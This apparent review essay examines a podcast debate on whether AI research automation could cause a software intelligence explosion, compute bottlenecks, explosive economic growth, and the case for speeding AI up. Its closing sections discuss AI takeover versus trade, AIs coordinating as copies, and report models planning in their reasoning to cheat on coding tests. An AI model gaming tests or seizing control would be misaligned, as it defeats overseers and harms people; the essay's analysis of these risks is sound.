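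Davidson's most important objection concerns the other half of Patel's loop. Researchers need computing power to run experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Doubling both inputs in the CES function doubles research effort, whatever the elasticity. The sixfold cap then disappears, and the outcome again depends on whether r is above 1.

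A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter. Each of these uses a sizeable share of a company's chips, so better algorithms don't make room for more of them. Davidson answers that the world can run far fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips. Yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed, which makes it hard to believe that it depends strictly on near-frontier experiments. This doesn't show that researchers could do without more hardware, since the computing power they had for smaller experiments grew a lot over those years.

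Davidson also argues that a cap as low as sixfold is implausible because unlimited brilliant researchers could do so much. This is less persuasive, because the two sides disagree about how much those researchers could do without more chips.

Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. The table shows that where ρ falls in this range matters little when research labour is ten times today's level but enormously when it is a million times, so a shortage of compute might not matter much until late in the process. Davidson tentatively gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute (hardware multiplied by software efficiency) could grow by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without new hardware.

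Erdil's 10% is for a much smaller event. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, three months at ten times that pace would make them about 16 times as efficient, compared with Davidson's 100,000. But Davidson seems to assume that AI has already taken over the research, whereas Erdil's figure includes the chance that AI doesn't take it over within ten years.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also argues that r is probably above 1. It estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, and finds that research effort has been growing more slowly than that. The six-month figure is a compromise between about eight months for training and about four for the cost of running a model, which also falls when hardware gets cheaper or sellers accept lower profits. Efficiency figures miss some progress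 because they don't count entirely new abilities.

These estimates involve a lot of judgment. Davidson started from Epoch's r of 1.4 for computer vision, raised it to about 4 to allow for smarter models and improvements made after the main training, then lowered it to a median of 1.2 to allow for fixed hardware and approaching physical limits. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median is 4. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* used guesses of this kind in a simulation, which gave about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten would.

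Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated a roughly 50% chance that a software-only singularity is feasible. Greenblatt assumed that algorithms were improving 3.5-fold a year while computing power grew fourfold and effective research labour 1.6-fold, and gave compute 40% of the weight in research. A reader corrected the calculation and got an effective r of 0.9, just too low for acceleration. Davidson then argued that doubling algorithmic efficiency is worth about two doublings of research labour, since models become smarter as well as cheaper. This debatable assumption raises r to 1.8, which is high enough for acceleration, and Greenblatt's estimate rose to about 60%.

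### Surveys and company data

Patel cited a survey in which Kokotajlo had asked AI researchers how much progress they would make with much less computing power, but he gave the result in two incompatible ways. He said at one point that researchers with a thirtieth of the compute would make a third of their usual progress, and at another that a tenth of the compute would reduce their progress by a third.

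The likely source is a Slack poll in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast. Six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute, and the median answer was 60% of their usual speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because work at the leading companies needs more compute, and then extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. They chose a thirtieth because a researcher who works 30 times as fast has only that fraction of the compute for each hour of work. Since 22% of 30 is nearly 7, they concluded that speeding everyone up 30-fold would make research about seven times faster.

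Nobody in the poll was asked about working with a thirtieth of the compute, and the 22% is mostly the forecasters' judgment. Erdil also objected that a researcher with fewer chips still benefits from what everyone else discovers with more. A poll of individuals therefore can't show what would happen if the whole industry had a thirtieth of the compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should have responded by using much more of it per employee, and they did. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, meaning that compute and labour are good substitutes.

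Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. The largest models had grown so fast that these experiments had become more expensive relative to researchers' pay, yet companies were spending a growing share of their money on them. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Software progress could then explode only if ideas got easier to find as algorithms improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

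The data can't show which version is right. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, a ratio The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the estimate near zero could be badly wrong.

Whitfill and Anson Ho of Epoch later argued, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, that little more could be learned from existing data. They used growth rates from OpenAI, where computing power had grown about 3.7-fold a year and staff 2.3-fold, and a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency. Their formula gives compute two-thirds of the weight and labour one-third, which puts r at about 0.96. If compute then stops growing, only labour's third still counts, and the effective r falls to about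 0.3. Greenblatt's corrected figure of 0.9 came from the same kind of calculation, with less weight on compute and slower growth in labour.

Ho and Whitfill also criticise the Jones equation itself. It puts no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that enough researchers could make almost instant progress, although in reality they would have to wait for experiments to finish. It also includes the number of AIs but not their intelligence, even though infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, wouldn't be much use.

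Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how much each group discovers. Other experiments could test whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones, and how much apparent software progress comes from better data. These experiments would address the disagreement far more directly than another estimate of r. But Ho and Whitfill concede that testing ideas at the largest scale takes as much computing power as training a leading model, which few organisations have.

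Newer theoretical work adds detail to the models but doesn't supply the missing measurements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour, experiments, training and running AI researchers as separate possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes AI that gets cheaper from AI that learns to do research tasks only people could do before, but it leaves out the compute needed for experiments.

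### Evidence from 2026

Patel told the guests about a highly paid AI researcher who said AI saved four to eight hours a week on familiar work and 24 to 36 hours on unfamiliar work. Erdil was sceptical because the data he had seen didn't show research accelerating that much.

The evidence for a speed-up is much better now. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, and METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled. But the leading companies have also been adding chips, so the doubling could come partly from running more experiments. It doesn't show how fast progress would be if the supply of chips stopped growing.

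In software development more broadly, a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). The much smaller rise in releases fits Erdil and Besiroglu's general view of bottlenecks.

It is weak evidence about chips, however. Most software doesn't need giant experiments before release, and the delay may come from people reviewing code or deciding what to build. AI that fully automated research would do those things too. Kokotajlo and Lifland had also expected coding to speed up much more than research. In their forecast, an AI that makes coding about 100 times faster speeds up algorithmic progress only fivefold, because researchers still have to choose experiments and wait for the results.

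They define the speed-up as how many weeks of algorithmic progress without recent AI would equal one week with it, with computing power nearly fixed. An AI company could measure this by giving similar teams the same number of chips and letting only some teams use AI for research.

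## Growth through broad automation, and the case for hastening it

Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI research to run short of chips if only the software improves. They don't expect the same shortage to hold back the whole economy, because an economy full of AI workers can build more chips and everything else those workers need.

Today a country can use its output to build more machines, but its workforce grows slowly whatever it spends. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a standard formula for output, Y = AL^0.7 K^0.3, where L is labour, K is capital and A is productivity. Doubling capital alone raises output by 23%, while doubling both labour and capital doubles it. Once AI can do people's jobs, buying chips adds labour, so a country can reinvest its output in both inputs, which then produce more output. A bigger economy also makes more discoveries, which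 raises A. If ideas get harder to find at the rate economists have measured in the United States, growth accelerates as long as doubling all labour and capital raises output by at least 60%.

Besiroglu told Patel that an H100 chip costs about $30,000 and does about as many operations per second as a brain. If it ran software as good as a brain's and earned a US wage of $50,000 to $100,000 a year, it would earn back its price in four to seven months. From this he roughly estimated that the economy would double in about a year.

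Nobody has such software yet, and in early 2025 the AI industry was earning only about $10,000 a year per H100. Wages would also have to hold up while companies added millions of AI workers, and Erdil expects them to fall eventually. The result also depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. In the 2023 calculation, growth exceeds 30% a year if the hardware for one AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy invests. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, the hardware costs about $15,000 and investing 20% of output is enough. At the higher estimate of 10¹⁶, it costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. At the rate the two assumed, though, chip prices fall tenfold in about eight years.

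### Ordinary work or research

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett argue that AI will add most by doing whatever the economy now pays people most to do. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. The heads of several AI companies instead expect most of the benefit to come through science. US labour productivity (output per hour worked) grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Erdil and Barnett attribute about 0.4 points of this to research and development (R&D), and about half of the total to capital deepening (more equipment per worker). Much of the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

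The main weakness of this accounting is that research makes much of the other investment worthwhile. When an office buys computers, that counts as capital deepening, but without research there would be no computers. Patel similarly argued that the big difference between 1750 and today is technology. Erdil replied that inventions need a lot of building before they are useful. Edison had to try many filaments to get a practical light bulb, then build power stations because homes had no electricity.

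Erdil and Barnett also tried assuming that R&D causes all productivity growth that extra equipment doesn't explain. Even then, 1% more R&D spending adds only about 0.3% to output, half as much as 1% more labour does. This answers the question of total value well, but it doesn't show which jobs AI will take over first.

### The GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), released a month before the interview, simulates the feedback loop between AI investment and automation. Investment buys chips and better algorithms. Training with more computing power lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and the remaining computing power runs digital workers that do them. Part of what they produce is reinvested in AI. During this automation, the economy grows at 2 to 20 times its usual 3% a year. In *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), Potlogea and Ho found that growth can pass 20% when AI has automated only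 30% of tasks, though growth above 30% requires automating 50 to 70% of them.

GATE assumes that AI will be able to do every job, so it can't show that this will happen. It also lets AI replace manual workers without any robots. But the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which would make growth faster. Epoch AI advises against reading the results as precise predictions, and some of them look odd. The default settings give 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. They also give an ideal AI investment of $25 trillion for 2025, about 60 times the capital spending of the four biggest technology companies that year. Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world is investing too little, but it could equally mean that the model makes AI labour too easy to get.

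### Objections to explosive growth

Economists often raise the Baumol effect, in which industries that become very productive also become cheap, so the slow ones make up a growing share of the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this but want critics to say how large the slow part is and how much it holds back the rest. They add that people whose jobs AI takes can move into the jobs that remain. Once they do, output in Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 model rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where f is the share of tasks AI can't do and a more negative ρ means tasks depend on each other more. Output rises a hundredfold if f is 10% and ρ is −1, and eightfold if f is 25% and ρ is −2.

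These are one-off gains, so growth depends on how quickly they arrive. A hundredfold rise averages 30% a year only if it happens within about 18 years, and an eightfold rise only if it happens within eight. This is a problem for people who expect slow automation. They reply that most of the gain comes near the end, when AI takes over the last tasks that were limiting the rest of production.

Charles Jones, whose equation Epoch used for software research, also thinks the large gains come late, but he draws a more cautious conclusion. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, supply the kind of numbers Besiroglu wanted. If AI continues historical patterns, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy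 behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until about 2060.

Coey objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that new ideas in this model improve all tasks in the same way, and suggests letting innovation target particular tasks. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, but predicts at least 30% by then because it expects automation to come sooner. Even 13% by 2040 would be far ahead of Erdil's forecast.

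The economist Tyler Cowen told Patel that most of sub-Saharan Africa still lacks reliable clean water, though the intelligence needed to provide it isn't scarce. Besiroglu and Erdil agreed. They think this counts against expecting miracles from geniuses in a data centre, but not against growth in an economy where everything expands together. Some countries' laws or customs will get in the way, and those countries will fall behind. Erdil thinks the United States alone would be big enough for explosive growth.

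Erdil considers regulation the strongest objection. He said it would be reasonable to give a 10, 15 or 20% chance that worldwide rules will slow AI enough to prevent explosive growth. Countries have refrained from cloning people, although cloning is worth far less than AI. The 2023 review compares AI with nuclear weapons, which countries have controlled only imperfectly. It also cites England's bans on exporting machines and on the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, when smugglers got both out anyway. Taking all the objections together in the review, Erdil and Besiroglu thought explosive growth this century was about as likely as not if AGI arrives. They sounded much more confident in the interview.

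Mowshowitz complained that Erdil and Besiroglu list bottleneck after bottleneck and then assert that there will be rapid growth anyway. Their claims are consistent, because the number of chips stays fixed in a software-only singularity, whereas chips, factories and workers all multiply under broad automation. But factories and equipment would have to grow by roughly 30% a year. China's economy grew by about 10% a year for long periods and 15% at best, and Erdil and Besiroglu see no serious reason to doubt that AI could help double that. They are much more skeptical that AI could get around a shortage of chips.

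### The case for speed

Erdil told Patel that the gain in wealth and new products would probably be greater than the gain since 1800. Wages would rise at first, because AI would do part of a job and make the worker more productive at the rest. Competition from AI would eventually push wages down, but he expects people to own enormous amounts of capital by then. Besiroglu said many Americans already have homes and retirement accounts, which would soar in value. Erdil thinks people without capital would be much better off too, though he left open how. Mowshowitz doubted that even owners would be safe, because property rights have never been secure in the long run and would be even less secure for people whom AIs had overwhelmed.

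Besiroglu put the cost of a year's delay at perhaps tens of trillions of dollars in consumption. Erdil reached a much larger figure by counting lives. He said each year of delay might lead to the deaths of 100 million people alive today, or perhaps 150 or 200 million. At $10 million per life, a value sometimes used in rich countries, 100 million lives come to $1,000 trillion, roughly nine times the world's annual output.

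These death tolls are too high. About 60 million people die worldwide each year, so at present a year's delay couldn't cause 100 million deaths, even if AI would have prevented every death. Annual deaths are rising as the world's population ages, so the lowest of Erdil's numbers could be closer to the truth by the time he expects full automation, but the higher ones would still be too high.

Erdil also said that anyone who thinks speeding up is a bad idea must take a long-termist view, which gives great weight to the distant future. This is wrong, because delay could be justified by counting only people alive today. Sixty million people are about 0.7% of the 8.2 billion now living. If a year's delay reduced the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points, it would save more of them, on average, than it lost. Erdil's figure of 100 million raises the threshold to only 1.2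 points.

The argument therefore depends on whether delay makes AI safer, and Erdil doubts that it does. He thinks alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, needs ever more computing power. He said that researchers limited to the computers of 2016 would have found none of the things that later proved useful, and that a pause now would be just as fruitless.

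This argument has some merit, since nobody could study how chatbots mislead people before there were chatbots. But today's models already misbehave in ways that can be studied, and a pause would leave researchers with those models rather than the ones from 2016. Alignment research may need both powerful models and time, and getting more powerful models sooner leaves less time to study each one. When Patel asked whether speeding up would help with alignment, Erdil didn't claim that it would. He said only that if it makes no difference, people might as well have the benefits a year earlier.

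### Doubts about steering the future

Besiroglu and Erdil also think that people today have little power to improve the distant future. Besiroglu, borrowing a question from the economist Robin Hanson, asked what someone in the 1500s could have done, with only the knowledge of the time, to make today's world better. Patel suggested that British abolitionists had managed something similar in the 1700s. Erdil thinks slavery ended mainly because it became inefficient in an industrial economy, and noted that Russia freed its serfs in the 1860s without British pressure. Patel replied that perhaps 20% of people under Roman rule were slaves, and that a historian had attributed this to Rome's developed economy. If so, economic progress can't be relied on to end slavery.

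Erdil's other example was about planning. Before the Second World War, the British government expected bombing to cause hundreds of thousands of casualties within weeks. There were fewer in six years of war than it had expected in the first three weeks. Its fear of bombers was still justified, since, as Patel pointed out, firebombing later killed 84,000 people in Tokyo in a single night.

Erdil would still try to give present AI systems good values and build institutions that can adapt, instead of writing detailed plans that will soon be obsolete. He granted that people now have far more influence over the future than most generations did, though he thinks it is small in absolute terms. But many of those who want to slow AI down are worried about the next few decades, and preventing a catastrophe in that time doesn't require predicting what people will value in a thousand years.

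### Why they expect trade rather than takeover

Erdil accepts that AIs will eventually drive most of the economy and could probably take over if they all decided to. But he argues that they would have little reason to, just as the United States has little to gain from invading Sentinel Island or Guatemala. AIs that already received almost all the world's income would gain little by taking the rest, and they would undermine the rules that let them cooperate with each other. Erdil also doubts that AIs would act as a group, any more than young people do. Besiroglu adds that two sides with conflicting goals usually go to war only if one misjudges the other's strength or considers something too sacred to bargain over, since otherwise both would do better to make a deal.

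Patel's counterexample was the East India Company, which could have kept trading with India's rulers but conquered them instead. Conquerors don't have to be united to win. Cortés had to fight off a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and the native population still lost. AIs should cooperate more easily than the Spanish did, because many would be copies of each other. Erdil agreed that such conquests were a relevant comparison and that a takeover was possible.

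Mowshowitz asked why AIs that controlled nearly everything wouldn't take the rest, or why they would preserve the public goods people need to survive. I think his is the better argument, because even a small gain is worth taking if nobody can resist. Sentinel Island is also a poor example for Erdil, because it belongs to India, whose laws forbid outsiders to approach. The islanders are protected by a stronger society that has chosen to leave them alone. Whether AIs would make the same choice depends on their values, which is why people work on alignment.

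The two sides also disagree about how bad it would be for AIs to gain control. Besiroglu worries much less about this happening peacefully than violently, since people could still benefit from a vastly larger economy. Erdil doesn't expect biological humans to be making all the important decisions in a million years, even without AI. Patel objected that AI might take the world in a very different direction, as well as speeding up change. People who share Kulveit's fear of gradual disempowerment consider even a peaceful loss of control dangerous.

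Erdil's biggest reason for optimism is the behaviour of today's AIs. Patel brought up OpenAI research in which models planned, in their written reasoning, to cheat on coding problems. Erdil compared this to giving students a test with the answers on the back. Patel replied that Cortés and the East India Company were human too, and Erdil agreed. Even if AIs behave no worse than people, that is little comfort, because they would have far more power than any conqueror.
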